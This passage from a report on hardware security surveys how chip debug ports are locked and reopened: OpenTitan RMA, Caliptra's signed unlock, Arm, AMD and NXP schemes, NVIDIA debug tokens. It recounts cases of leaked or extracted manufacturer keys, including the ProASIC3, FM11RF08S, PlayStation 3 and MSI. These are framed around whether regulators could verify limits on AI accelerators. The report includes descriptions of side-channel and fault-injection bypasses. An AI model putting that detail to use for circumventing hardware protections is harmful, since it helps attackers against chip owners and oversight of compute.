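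Someone with a valid RMA token would have had a reason to attack this command, because it keeps them from the owner's data. They would still have had to fake the flash controller's confirmation three times. Reading the source code wouldn't have revealed the weakness. Each company that builds an OpenTitan chip runs this conversion with its own settings, so each has to repeat the check on its own design.

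The attempt counter was easier to disturb. About 18% of the 853 single faults tested could stop it from going up. This doesn't help an attacker guess a 128-bit token, but it would matter if a manufacturer used short or predictable tokens. Nasahl and colleagues judge the controller's protection adequate overall. Their method covers faults in the logic and doesn't show how many gates a real laser pulse would hit at once.

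Other fixes came from routine development. An earlier version of the controller copied the new state into its working register before burning it into the fuses. Schaffner's *Do not latch new LC state in register* removed this shortcut as potentially dangerous, because it required extra logic to stop the chip from acting on the new state too early. The project test in Williams's *Enter RMA LC_STATE and check flash access and wipe* fills the flash memory of a chip in DEV, moves the chip to RMA and confirms that the old contents are erased when nobody interferes with the process.

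More bugs of this kind are likely to turn up. Ah-kiow and Tan (2024), in *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, examined 170 hardware bugs that OpenTitan's developers had fixed by May 2023 and found that 53% had potential security implications. The figure covers the whole chip, including many blocks unrelated to life-cycle states. It is also hard to compare with closed designs, whose makers rarely publish bug records as OpenTitan does.

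Much of the closest checking of OpenTitan has involved people from the project. Most of the *SYNFI* team worked at Google or lowRISC, which both develop it, and Dominic Rizzo of Google worked on both that study and the fuse audit. They know the design well and published the faults they found, but a regulator would probably want a review by people with no stake in the result.

Such a review would also have to cover the chip as built. OpenTitan's source code contains a temporary unlock for blank test chips, in case their fuse memory doesn't work. According to a comment in the code, a setting will remove the unlock from production chips when the maker compiles the design. The maker chooses the setting, so a buyer can't tell from the public code whether a chip has the unlock.

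## Signed unlock of chips in service

A chip that enters the RMA state never returns to service, so its maker can't use that state to examine an accelerator the customer still needs. Some makers therefore add a second kind of unlock that temporarily opens a chip in service. This unlock usually relies on a digital signature. The maker keeps a private key, and the chip opens its debug port only for someone who supplies a valid signature made with that key.

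### Why makers want to reopen the port

A maker can permanently disable JTAG by burning a fuse. ASSET InterTech, which sells JTAG test tools, points out that the maker then can't diagnose a failure at a customer's site if only the debug port can show the cause. The companies that build the chip into their products also lose the JTAG functions they use to test circuit boards and load software.

Sending a faulty chip back doesn't always help. ASSET InterTech mentions "no fault found" (NFF) cases, in which a returned unit works normally on the repair bench. The fault may appear only with the customer's cooling, power supply or programs. An engineer who can debug the chip in the customer's system has a better chance of catching the fault. If the cause is software, the customer can keep the chip.

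Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), a standard for this kind of unlock, lists other uses, including extracting logs and recovering devices that no longer start. These jobs need different amounts of access. In *Cultivating Security*, Vafaei, Saha and colleagues argue that someone debugging ordinary programs should never have access to the processor that handles a chip's secrets. They also consider passwords a poor way to control access, because a password does little to identify the person using it.

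### How Caliptra checks a request

Caliptra 2.1, released in October 2025, includes a signed unlock for data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes the procedure. CHIPS Alliance (2025) names Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as project partners, although that doesn't show which of their products use this version.

To unlock a crashing accelerator that contains Caliptra for debugging in a cloud company's data centre, someone has to turn on a pin called "debug intent" before the chip comes out of reset. Software on the chip can't turn the pin on later, so an intruder who has taken over the server or stolen the maker's signing keys can't unlock the chip from software alone. But if the circuit board's designer connects the pin to a management controller on the company's network, anyone who takes over that controller can turn the pin on remotely.

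When the chip detects the pin, its hardware clears the device seed and any random bits the owner has added. This happens before the chip checks any signature, so the debugger should never have access to a chip that holds its real secrets. A vandal with access to the pin can also leave the chip without its identity until someone restarts it properly, but doesn't get into the chip.

The engineer then requests one of up to eight unlock levels. The chip answers with its identifier and a 48-byte random number, the challenge. The engineer can forward these to the maker, which can keep its private keys in a secure building and send back only the signed reply. CHIPS Alliance specifies a reply of 7,500 bytes, nearly all of it in these fields:

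| Part of the reply | Size in bytes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identifier | 32 | Using the reply on another chip |
| Unlock level | 1 | Turning permission for one level into permission for another |
| Challenge | 48 | Replaying an old reply |
| P-384 and ML-DSA-87 public keys | 96 and 2,592 | Signing with keys the maker never approved |
| P-384 and ML-DSA-87 signatures | 96 and 4,628 | Forging a reply after a break in one of the two schemes |

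The chip requires valid P-384 and ML-DSA-87 signatures, so an attacker would have to break both schemes. A large quantum computer could break P-384, which is an elliptic-curve scheme. ML-DSA-87 uses different mathematics that should resist quantum computers, but cryptographers have had much less time to look for flaws in it. The ML-DSA key and signature take up 96% of the message, but engineers unlock chips so rarely that this hardly matters.

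The chip's read-only code hashes the two public keys together and compares the result with a hash stored in fuses. Each level has its own hash, so a maker can use separate keys for separate levels. The hash takes 48 bytes of fuses per level, while the keys would take 2,688. If the hashes match, the code checks both signatures, which cover the identifier, the level and the challenge.

CHIPS Alliance's list of these checks omits comparing the returned identifier and challenge with the ones the chip sent. Without that comparison, an old reply would still carry valid signatures, so it would work again on any chip with the same fused hashes. The code may well make the comparison, but anyone reviewing a product should confirm that it does.

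If every check passes, the code records the approved level in a register, and the rest of the chip opens whatever that level allows. The signatures don't protect this register from a laser like the one Plin used on the RP2350, so the designer has to protect it separately. Firmware can also run the procedure after startup, but only if the pin was on when the chip came out of reset.

### A password for the factory

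Caliptra also has a simpler unlock for the stage when the factory loads a chip's keys. A tester supplies a 256-bit password, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with a hash in its fuses. The comparison takes the same time wherever the first wrong byte is, so an attacker can't learn the correct value by timing it. This password is separate from the token that first unlocks a blank chip.

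The tester still has to turn on the pin, and the hardware still clears the secrets. But the chip sends no challenge and offers only one level of access. Anyone who records the password on its way to the chip can reuse it on that chip and on every other chip with the same password.

CHIPS Alliance accepts this because chips at that stage should be inside an authorised company's building. That assurance is weaker if the building belongs to a contractor. However, the read-only code accepts the password only in the manufacturing state, so a leaked password does not work once a chip has moved to production.

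### How long the secrets stay cleared

CHIPS Alliance's specification contradicts itself about what happens to the secrets. One passage says the unlock leaves them "irreversibly destroyed". Others say entering debug mode leaves them "temporarily zeroized" (overwritten with zeros).

The unlock clears the registers that hold copies of the secrets but leaves the originals in the fuses. Erasing the fuses takes a separate command, which CHIPS Alliance intends for chips that are changing owners or going out of use. At its next cold start, the chip reloads the seed from the fuses and, if the pin is off by then, regains its normal identity. A permanent wipe would defeat the purpose of the unlock, because a chip without its seed could no longer prove its identity.

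This works well for an owner with nothing to hide. A checker has more reason to worry about changes that outlast the unlock, like those that exposed Intel's chipset keys. Caliptra's main protection against this is the cold start, after which it measures each stage of firmware again. A setting elsewhere on the chip could still cause trouble if it survived power loss, such as one in flash memory that Caliptra doesn't measure. The company that builds the chip would have to rule that out.

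Caliptra mixes the debug state into a set of keys that firmware uses for long-term storage, so a debugger can't use them to decrypt data the chip stored while it was locked. OpenTitan does much the same with the life-cycle state.

### PROD_END does not stop the unlock

In OpenTitan, the PROD_END life-cycle state permanently rules out debugging. Caliptra reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle controller and the state's name, but its PROD_END rules out only RMA, so the signed unlock still works.

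This is easy to miss in the documentation. The provisioning guide from CHIPS Alliance shows only the life-cycle controller as open in PROD_END. In a table in the hardware specification, one row for PROD_END shows every debug signal off, but a second row shows that an unlock can turn two of them on. According to the specification's text, the pin starts the procedure in both PROD and PROD_END. The hardware reports both states to Caliptra's core as "production", so the read-only code has no obvious way to allow the unlock in one and refuse it in the other.

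A regulator that required PROD_END on Caliptra chips would therefore still leave the maker able to unlock them. To prevent this, the maker would also have to leave out the unlock keys. The code rejects any unlock level above the number of keys it finds, so a chip with none should refuse every request. The factory would have to lock the empty fuses so that nobody could add a key later. A reviewer would also need to read the maker's startup code, which copies the key hashes from the fuses and passes their number to Caliptra.

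### What the eight levels open

The lowest level opens the debug ports of Caliptra's own processor and of the small companion processor that runs the maker's firmware. CHIPS Alliance leaves the other seven levels to the integrator, the company that builds Caliptra into a larger chip. The integrator might use one level to open the JTAG port for the whole chip and another to turn on scan in the parts outside Caliptra. Scan inside Caliptra stays off during a signed unlock.

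The levels could help a maker share repair work with contractors. The maker could set up one level to expose only error records, give a contractor the keys for it, and keep the more powerful keys. But an outsider can't learn from the public specification what level five does on a particular accelerator, and that level may do something else on the next model.

That is a problem for a regulator, because a licence check or a computation counter could sit outside Caliptra, in circuits that the integrator designed. One of the higher levels might let a debugger change the counter. The regulator would need the maker's list of what each level opens, and a way to check that it is right.

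Secrets outside Caliptra are also the integrator's responsibility. Caliptra signals the rest of the chip when debugging is about to start so that other blocks can clear their secrets. If the integrator ignores that signal, Caliptra's seed is safe, but a debugger might still find a customer's data or model weights in the accelerator's memory.

### OpenTitan's case against temporary unlock

The OpenTitan project considered a temporary unlock for production chips and decided against it, partly because of the work involved. Its designers thought an unlock should expire after a set time and a set number of restarts. The chip would therefore need a tamper-proof timer and a restart count that survived power loss. It would also need a signed challenge to prevent replay. These additions would put more code and storage in the part of the chip that most needs to stay simple.

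Caliptra uses the signed challenge. It doesn't need a count of restarts, because a cold start with the pin off returns the chip to normal. But CHIPS Alliance's procedure includes no time limit, and servers can run for months without losing power. A chip could stay unlocked that long if an engineer forgets to restart it after debugging.

Signatures only establish who may open the port, so they don't remove the risk of an unnoticed takeover, which is OpenTitan's most serious objection. Caliptra allows the unlock despite this risk, but makes the seed inaccessible before the port opens so that whoever takes over the chip can't use its identity.

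Both decisions are reasonable for their chips. OpenTitan's main purpose is to protect secrets, whereas Caliptra can be one small block in an expensive accelerator, most of which has nothing to do with security and may need debugging. A regulator might still prefer OpenTitan's rule, because the regulator would rely on the chip without sharing in the savings on repairs.

### Unlocks from AMD, NXP and Arm

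AMD's Versal chips, which combine processors with reprogrammable logic, have a signed unlock. AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026) explains that when a Versal chip uses secure boot, its JTAG port is mostly closed but can still receive a signed message. Burning the hash of a public key into the fuses automatically enables the unlock, so a company that sets up secure boot also gets the unlock unless it burns another fuse to disable it permanently. The chip can log and ignore a message with a bad signature, or it can go into lockdown. Lockdown is stricter, but it might let anyone who can reach the port disable the chip.

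NXP's older scheme is weaker. As ASSET InterTech describes it, a processor in the i.MX 6 family sends its identifier as the challenge and expects a secret value in return. Because the identifier never changes, the correct response doesn't either, and anyone who records it can reuse it on that chip. The company that builds the product chooses the secret values. It can give every chip the same value, keep a database of different values, or calculate each one from a formula. A leak of the shared value, the database or the formula would let an attacker unlock every chip in the product line. NXP's *Secure JTAG for i.MXRT1170* (2021) describes a secret-key scheme for a later family too.

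The i.MX 6's secured mode also leaves test functions available to everyone, including what ASSET InterTech lists as "scan/boundary scan". Boundary scan only reads and sets the chip's pins, to check the wiring on a board. If the internal scan chains are also open, an attacker might recover keys through them without using the debug port.

Some of NXP's wireless microcontrollers use signatures to control debug access. *Debug authentication on RW612/RW610*, from the documentation for NXP's provisioning software, SPSDK, describes how the debugger answers a 32-byte random challenge with a signature and a certificate that states which parts of the chip the debugger may open. According to SPSDK's *RW61x Debug Authentication*, the product's maker can choose whether the chip checks that the certificate names that particular device. Without this check, one engineer's certificate could work on many chips,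 which is convenient in a laboratory but risky elsewhere.

Arm's standard gives the most control over who may unlock what. The maker can use its main key to sign a certificate for a repair company, which can sign another for one of its technicians. The maker then rarely needs the main key and can keep it offline. Each certificate can restrict the holder to one life-cycle state, one family of chips or a single device, and limit which permissions the holder may request.

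The chip grants a permission only if the technician asks for it, every certificate in the chain allows it, and the chip's own fixed mask allows it. Arm writes this as a calculation on strings of bits, in which AND gives 1 only when all its inputs are 1:

granted = requested AND certificates AND chip mask

For permissions that the mask blocks, the chip uses a preset value, normally 0. Arm leaves designers to decide what each bit means. With four invented permissions, the calculation might look like this:

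| | Read logs | Halt ordinary programs | Halt secure programs | Use scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician requests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certificates allow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chip mask allows | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip grants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The technician can only read the logs. The mask is the most interesting part for a regulator because the factory can put it in fuses, and any permission it blocks then stays blocked whatever the maker signs later.

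Arm's standard lets designers use a weaker challenge, such as a serial number combined with a counter, if a chip lacks a good source of random numbers. That can work if the counter never repeats. Under the standard, a cold reset should lock a production chip again. The standard doesn't cover how the chip enforces the result, so two chips that follow it may differ a lot in how well they resist a fault on the wires that control debugging.

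Arm's standard also does not require the chip to prove its identity to the debugger. Vafaei and colleagues worry that a fake chip could collect private code from an engineer who thinks it is real. In their design, the chip and the debugger both present certificates, and the maker's server issues the debugger's certificate for one specific chip. The added circuits increased the area of a prototype based on an open-source processor by 0.8%.

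### Keys that have to outlast the chip

A maker that fuses an unlock key into a chip relies on the signature scheme staying secure for as long as anyone uses the chip. With Caliptra, the factory burns the hashes for all the unlock levels before the chip ships, then locks that part of the fuses. The reference fuse map from CHIPS Alliance has bits for revoking the keys that sign firmware, but none for the unlock keys. If someone breaks the signature schemes or steals the private keys, the maker has no fuse to burn to make chips already sold reject the unlock keys.

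Signature schemes become less secure over time. Anyone who factors an RSA key can sign with it, and shorter keys are easier to factor. NIST's guidance SP 800-131A ruled out 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013. But a chip that checks unlock requests with such a key can't switch to a longer one if the key's hash is stored in fuses.

Arm's 2022 standard uses RSA keys of 3,072 or 4,096 bits, or elliptic curves. These are far harder for ordinary computers to break than the keys in older designs, but a large quantum computer could break them all. Arm's *adac-rs*, a set of tools for the standard, now supports ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme. This helps with new chips, but a chip whose read-only code can verify only RSA signatures will never accept an ML-DSA one. Caliptra 2.1 is better prepared because it already requires signatures from two unrelated schemes, so if one were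 broken, the other would still protect the port.

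## Manufacturer keys and service modes that escaped control

If a manufacturer can't revoke an unlock key, everyone who relies on its chips depends on the manufacturer to keep that key secret for as long as the chips are in use. Several manufacturers have failed to keep theirs secret. Some put the key in every product, where a buyer could extract it, and others lost control of it along with the rest of their files.

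### Keys that researchers extracted from chips

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. The American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe. It is used in military equipment and the Boeing 787. A configuration can represent years of design work. Actel told customers that the chip had no circuit for reading the configuration back, so nobody could do so "via JTAG or any other method".

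For *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) searched an Actel chip for undocumented JTAG commands. They started with the programming files that Actel's free design software produces, which contain many of these commands. They then tried other commands and noted which ones moved data through a register. One command required a 128-bit key. The right key opened the factory test and debug mode, and after more work on the control registers behind it, they could read out a customer's configuration.

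Researchers found Actel's factory key by measuring the chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the data it handles. An attacker guesses part of a key and looks for the small change that a correct guess causes. Actel had protected the factory key against this much better than the key that encrypts customers' updates. With an ordinary oscilloscope, an attacker would see the change only after guessing 32 consecutive bits correctly, and trying all 2^32 combinations at 15 seconds each would take about 2,000 years.

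Skorobogatov and Woods instead built a circuit that compares each reading with the previous one and measures only a narrow band of frequencies. Electronic noise grows with the square root of the width of that band, so narrowing it from 200 MHz to 20 kHz should reduce the noise about a hundredfold. They put the cost of the parts at under $100 and the extraction time at 32 hours.

The same key worked on all ProASIC3 chips and three related product lines, according to a reply from the researchers quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). The hidden functions also let them recover an erased configuration from faint traces left in the chip's memory cells. Microsemi could not patch chips it had already sold. Skorobogatov suggests ways to make the attack slower and more expensive in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, but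 writes that only a new chip design would remove the weakness.

A draft of the paper got out in May 2012 and started a public argument about the word "backdoor". Some reports blamed China, where the researchers had said the chip was made. Skorobogatov denies ever accusing China, and the researchers believed the chip's designers had added the access.

Microsemi replied that it disables the test facility in every chip it ships, and that once a customer has programmed a chip, entering test mode requires that customer's passcode. The researchers answered that the passcode protects test mode only if the customer also programs a special fuse, which Microsemi had not told customers about. They could also extract the passcode the same way as the factory key. Microsemi's strictest setting turns off passcode access, but the researchers reported that fault injection could undo this setting.

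Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), a blog post critical of both the researchers and Microsemi, suggests that both could be right. The researchers may have tested chips below the highest security level, which customers may not have known existed. The post still calls Microsemi's reply dishonest for ignoring the main finding, that someone could read the configuration at all.

Skorobogatov and Woods call an undocumented function a backdoor if it gives access to a customer's data that is supposed to be inaccessible. They found traces of the one in Actel's chip in the company's design software, so Actel's engineers evidently knew about it. Microsemi later confirmed to them that it was the factory test interface. A test interface can also be a backdoor in this sense, because a tester may well want to read back what is in a chip's memory. Actel's statements to customers about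 readback were wrong, but none of this shows that it meant to spy on them.

In 2020 Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released the FM11RF08S, a contactless access card chip compatible with NXP's MIFARE Classic. Researchers had broken MIFARE Classic many times, and Fudan added countermeasures that stopped every known attack that needed only the card. The card's memory has 16 sectors, each with two keys that the issuer can choose. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, tried commands that the card should have ignored and found that some started a login with an unknown key.

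Teuwen had already developed an attack on these cards, but it worked only on keys used in several places, and careful issuers avoid reusing keys. But Fudan had used one key for every sector of every card Teuwen could test, and the attack recovered it in two minutes.

Anyone with the key can read all the data on a card, whatever the issuer's settings, though Teuwen found no way to write with it. The key also makes the issuer's own keys much easier to find. Recovering them took about 17 minutes on a card with 32 different random keys, and 33 minutes in the worst case. Someone who handled the cards before delivery could record 36 bytes from each one and later recover its keys almost instantly.

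Quarkslab (2024), the security company where Teuwen works, reports finding such cards in hotels in the US, Europe and India. Fudan's previous model, on the market since at least 2007, allows similar access with a different key, which also works on some old cards from NXP and Infineon. Teuwen doesn't establish what the access was for. It may have been a factory test function, and Fudan may have copied an older design along with its key, but both are guesses. The practical damage is smaller than it sounds, because an attacker can already break any MIFARE Classic card if they also have access to its reader.

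### A repair tool that owners copied

Sony's PlayStation 3 has a factory and service mode for repairs. Technicians entered it with a "jig", a USB device that identified itself to the console as an official Sony tool. For faults that software couldn't fix, Sony's repair centres used JTAG and other connections on the circuit board, according to PSDevWiki's *Service Connectors*.

Hobbyists wrote programs that imitated the jig, including *PSGrade*, which runs on cheap microcontrollers, and *PS3Jig*, which runs on Sony's PSP handheld console. Each jig has an identity number, and anyone can change the number *PS3Jig* uses by editing its source code. This suggests that all the jigs depended on one master secret, because a program built from a single stolen jig could imitate only that jig. If so, Sony could not have solved the problem by blocking individual numbers.

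The secret may have come from the console itself. A console has to check the jig's answer, and if it used the same secret to do so, anyone who had already broken into a console could look for it there. A separate USB attack had let owners run their own software before the imitation jigs appeared. Owners then used service mode to return to older firmware that still had the flaw behind that attack. Sony could still keep those consoles off its online network by requiring current firmware, as GamesIndustry.biz describes.

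In late December 2010, a group called fail0verflow demonstrated that it had found the private key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, a more valuable secret than the jig's. Sony's signatures reused a number that should be random for each signature, and two signatures with the same number are enough to calculate the key. The Register's *Sony sues PlayStation 3 'hackers'* (2011) reports that unsigned programs could now run without any USB device. The group kept the key to itself and said it only wanted to run Linux on the console again. A hacker known as Geohot soon published another of the console's master keys, which let people decrypt and study the rest of its software.

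Sony sued, but a lawsuit couldn't make the keys secret again. Replacing them would have required new hardware, and new games would still have had to run on the millions of consoles already sold.

### Keys that computer makers lost

In 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards. The group demanded $4 million, according to BleepingComputer, and published the stolen files when MSI didn't pay. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), an analysis by the firmware-security company Binarly, found firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for more than a hundred. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs against a key whose hash the computer maker has burned into fuses, so a thief with the private key can sign malicious firmware that the computer will run.

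The files also contained a key for unlocking debugging on Intel platforms. Binarly identifies it as the Intel OEM Platform Key, which signs tokens for Orange, the debug level that Intel provides for computer makers. TechPowerUp reports that Mark Ermolov, whose work exposed Intel's fuse encryption keys, also concluded that the leak affected the Orange unlock. An Orange unlock lets someone control the main processor and the small processors that manage power and sensors through a USB port. Binarly doesn't report finding any secret for Red, the level that Intel keeps for itself.

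Binarly found the same key outside MSI, in source code from ASUS and on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. The key may be left over from development, in which case finished computers should reject it. But it appears on so many brands' devices that some companies probably kept a development key instead of making their own.

Binarly links the key to Gemini Lake and an earlier line of cheap processors, while the leaked Boot Guard keys affect newer processors. Binarly doesn't describe using the key to unlock a retail computer, so the number of machines at risk is uncertain.

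Computer makers have also lost control of keys without a theft. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that the laptop maker Clevo left Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package. It also describes a flaw in AMD processors, from the first Zen generation to at least Zen 4, that let Google researchers create microcode updates the chips accepted. AMD had protected the updates with an example key printed in a NIST publication.

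How much a leaked key matters later depends on where the device stores the matching public key or its hash. Matrosov and Pagani examined 80,000 firmware images from the past decade and found that 10% used test keys for Secure Boot, the feature that checks a computer's operating system at startup. Many of the test keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names, and one of the private keys had been public on GitHub for months. Secure Boot's keys are in rewritable memory, so computer makers could replace them with an update. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no new firmware with the problem. Boot Guard's key hash is in fuses, which can't be rewritten, so a computer that accepts a leaked key will always accept it. Caliptra also stores the hashes of its unlock keys in fuses.

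### Phones that left the factory unlocked

Apple sets the fuses of some iPhones so that its engineers can debug them. Apple doesn't sell these development phones, but some have left its supply chain and reached collectors and security researchers, who didn't need to extract a key or forge a token because Apple had already enabled debugging.

Researchers can use an open development iPhone to watch software run that they can't observe on a retail phone, and then look for flaws that both kinds of phone share. Plin used an unlocked RP2350 in the same way. Having an open iPhone doesn't unlock anyone else's, but it would be more dangerous if it contained a secret that retail phones share, because reading that secret would expose them all.

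Apple now officially offers researchers this kind of access through its Security Research Device programme, which provides a specially fused iPhone on which they can run commands without first defeating its protections. The programme gives researchers less reason to buy leaked prototypes. Apple chooses who gets a phone, and the latest round of applications closed on 30 October 2026.

### What a shared secret costs

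Suppose that extracting a secret from a chip costs $250,000, about what Plin's laser equipment cost. If a million chips share the secret, the attacker pays for one extraction and can use the result on all of them:

$250,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.25 per chip

If every chip has a different secret, the attacker has to start again for each one. At $250,000 per chip, attacking a million chips would cost $250 billion.

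That second figure is too high, because an attacker can reuse the laser and the knowledge of where to aim it. A fairer estimate for device-unique secrets separates the one-off cost, F, from the cost of each further extraction, v. For N chips:

cost per chip = F ÷ N + v

The last column of the table assumes a one-off cost of $250,000 and an invented $1,000 for each chip's preparation and labour.

| Chips attacked | Global secret | Device-unique, starting again each time | Device-unique, reusing the laboratory |
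|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $251,000 |
| 1,000 | $250 | $250,000 | $1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.25 | $250,000 | about $1,000 |

Device-unique secrets still make a very large difference, but at scale v matters most. A maker protecting a million chips should therefore worry less about how expensive the first attack is than about whether someone could make it cheap to repeat. The FM11RF08S shows how far v can fall. Even if the issuer gives every card different keys, software that uses Fudan's key can recover a card's keys in about half an hour at most.

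The table leaves out the cost of using a secret after extracting it. If a technician needs ten minutes to connect a debugger to each chip, that labour will cost far more than 25 cents. An unlock that works over a network avoids most of that labour, which is one reason to require a physical pin, as Caliptra does.

A global secret also becomes a better target as the maker sells more chips. If an unlock is worth $10 to each owner, an attacker can justify spending $10,000 to unlock a thousand chips and $10 million to unlock a million, even though the chip's defences are the same. With the ProASIC3, an attack using parts costing less than $100 exposed a key shared by four product lines, so the cost per chip was negligible. Publishing the key reduces that cost further, because later attackers can look it up.

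These savings matter less to an owner who only wants to forge reports, because one chip's key may be enough.

### Why a signing key acts like a global secret

A signed unlock token usually works on only one chip, but the maker signs the tokens for many chips with the same private key. Whoever has that key can sign a token for any of those chips at almost no extra cost. If stealing the key costs $250,000 and it works for a million chips, the attacker again pays 25 cents a chip. The challenge in a signed unlock doesn't prevent this, because the thief can sign the answer to a new challenge as easily as the maker can.

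The maker can choose N, the number of chips that accept the key. Using a separate key for every 10,000 chips would raise the thief's cost to $25 a chip, as long as the thief had to steal each key separately. Separate keys add little protection if they are all kept in the same safe or the same folder of source code. Makers can also divide the power to sign among several parties.

Per-device secrets have the same weakness if the maker calculates them all with one formula. A Fudan app checks whether a card is genuine by using a key that differs from card to card. The company's server calculates this key from the card's identification data, and it returned a key even when Teuwen sent made-up, all-zero data. Anyone could therefore request a card's key without having the card.

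A private signing key is easier to protect than the secrets in the ProASIC3 and the FM11RF08S, because the chip needs only the public key to check a signature. An attacker who takes the chip apart won't find the private key. They have to get it from the maker, by breaking into its network or bribing an employee, or hope that the maker has made a mistake like Sony's. A company can protect a key on one well-guarded computer much better than a secret in a million chips that other people hold. MSI kept its key on an ordinary company network, and attackers stole it.

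### From access cards to accelerators

Some of these attacks should be less likely on data-centre accelerators. Teuwen ordered sample cards from an online marketplace and a console cost a few hundred dollars, but far fewer hobbyists can afford to experiment on an H100. The ProASIC3 design is also more than twenty years old, and a newer root of trust that keeps only public keys for its unlock would have given Skorobogatov and Woods no secret key to extract.

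The MSI leak is a closer parallel because accelerators also pass through several companies on their way to a data centre, including firms that build the boards and servers. If those firms hold keys for signing firmware or debug tokens, the keys are only as safe as the least secure of their networks. Development hardware could also be a risk. Chip makers often give large customers early samples so they can prepare their software, and one of those customers may be the company a regulator wants to check.

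An AI company that wanted to escape a limit on its own chips would be in a similar position to the PlayStation owners, most of whom only had to download what a few skilled people had worked out, but the company would have far more money and a stronger motive.

Such a company would also have more to lose, because a regulator could inspect a few hundred large data centres and order the owner to replace chips that accept a leaked key. Sony couldn't inspect millions of consoles in people's homes, but it could block unlocked ones from its online games. An accelerator can train a model without contacting its maker, unless the chip needs a regularly renewed licence and the unlock leaves that check working.

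## Nvidia's debug tokens and how attestation reports an unlocked device

NVIDIA also uses signed unlocks, called debug tokens in its public manuals. These files make a device allow something it normally refuses. The manuals cover network devices in some detail but contain little about GPUs, which matter most to a regulator. A checker needs to know whether the device's next attestation report would show that someone had used a token, whatever the token unlocks.

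### Tokens for network cards, switches and cables

NVIDIA makes GPUs and also the network cards, switches and cables that connect them at high speed in an AI cluster. The manual page for NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* describes how to unlock one of these network devices in three steps. A tool collects details of the device in a file, a dedicated signing server signs the file, and a second tool installs the signed token. NVIDIA doesn't say there who runs the server or how it decides which requests to sign.

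The tools can do this in bulk. One command prepares requests for every suitable device it can find from a server, and another matches the signed tokens to the devices and installs them. This helps an engineer with a rack of faulty cards, but it would also help anyone who had stolen the signing key.

The main types of token are customer-support tokens and debug tokens. To request a debug token, the user also supplies a file of debug firmware, so the token probably allows that firmware on a card that would otherwise reject it. The manual page doesn't explain what a customer-support token unlocks.

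Both types have a simple version and a challenge-based version. According to NVIDIA's *Generating Firmware Secure and NV LifeCycle Configurations Files*, a token for a card or switch includes a list of MAC addresses, the hardware numbers that identify devices on a network. A token for a cable includes a value unique to that cable. These details tie the token to particular devices, but someone with a copy of a simple token could probably reinstall it on the same card. A challenge-based token is a response to a random number from the device, as in Caliptra's signed unlock, so an old copy should be useless.

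### Cleaning up a GB200 server

NVIDIA's GB200 systems combine its Grace processors with Blackwell GPUs. Under NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements*, operators who use a debug token on a compute tray, one of the servers in the rack, must remove the token and then restore the storage of the Grace processors and two management controllers to its factory state. The management controllers are small computers that administrators use to run the tray remotely.

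The rule implies that removing the token isn't enough, because any changed settings or software in this storage would remain. The changes that exposed Intel's chipset keys also remained after an unlock ended.

Operators have to carry out the reset themselves by sending commands to the management controllers, and NVIDIA's instructions include no way for an outsider to confirm that they did. An honest cloud company has good reason to do the reset because it protects the next customer who uses the tray, but an owner who had unlocked the tray to escape a limit could skip the reset.

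The rule also leaves out any storage that belongs to the GPUs, and the instructions don't cover it elsewhere. A debugger may be unable to make lasting changes to that storage on a Blackwell GPU, or NVIDIA may clear it some other way.

### What is public about GPU tokens

The evidence for GPU debug tokens comes from code that NVIDIA wrote for management controllers, dated 2023 to 2024, which Google hosts in a public repository. The code's debug token definitions list six types of device: GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs, two generations of ConnectX network card, a microcontroller, and the external root of trust, a security chip outside the device it protects.

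A token request contains the device's identifier, its firmware version, an identifier for a key pair, and a 32-byte challenge. The controller can query how much time a token has left, which suggests that at least some tokens expire. Caliptra's published unlock has no time limit. A device can refuse a request because it has no key configured, so NVIDIA may be able to ship devices that reject every token. A device can also refuse a request that comes through an interface it doesn't allow.

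The code doesn't show what a token unlocks on a GPU. The token might only turn on more detailed error logs, or it might let an engineer run debug firmware, halt the GPU's internal processors or read its memory. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have explained this elsewhere. A list of device types also doesn't prove that the GPUs NVIDIA sells accept tokens, though it would be odd to write code for a feature that no GPU had.

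| | ConnectX network cards | Data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Do tokens exist? | Yes, and customers' manuals explain how to request and install them | NVIDIA's management code includes GPUs as a token device type |
| Who signs them? | A dedicated server, operator not stated | Not public |
| What do they open? | Debug firmware, in the case of debug tokens; otherwise not explained | Not public |
| What can a checker see? | Which types of token are in use, or have been since the last reset | Whether debugging is "enabled" or "disabled" |

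The ConnectX column can't be used to fill the gaps in the GPU column, because a network card and a GPU contain different processors and different secrets. NVIDIA could use the same token format on both while unlocking much less on one of them.

### Flags in certificates and measurements

A device can report an unlock in the certificates for its keys. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, defines a method called DICE for deriving keys in stages as a device starts, and Caliptra follows it. Each stage receives a secret that depends on the software and settings the device has measured so far, so changing either also changes the keys. The certificate for a stage can include flags, such as the debug flag that Caliptra sets.

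The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, requires something in a device's report to change whenever its secret changes, and the reverse. A device that followed this rule couldn't switch to debug keys and keep sending the same report. But the flags are an optional part of the certificate. If a device leaves them out, the checker can't tell whether debugging is on and shouldn't assume that it is off.

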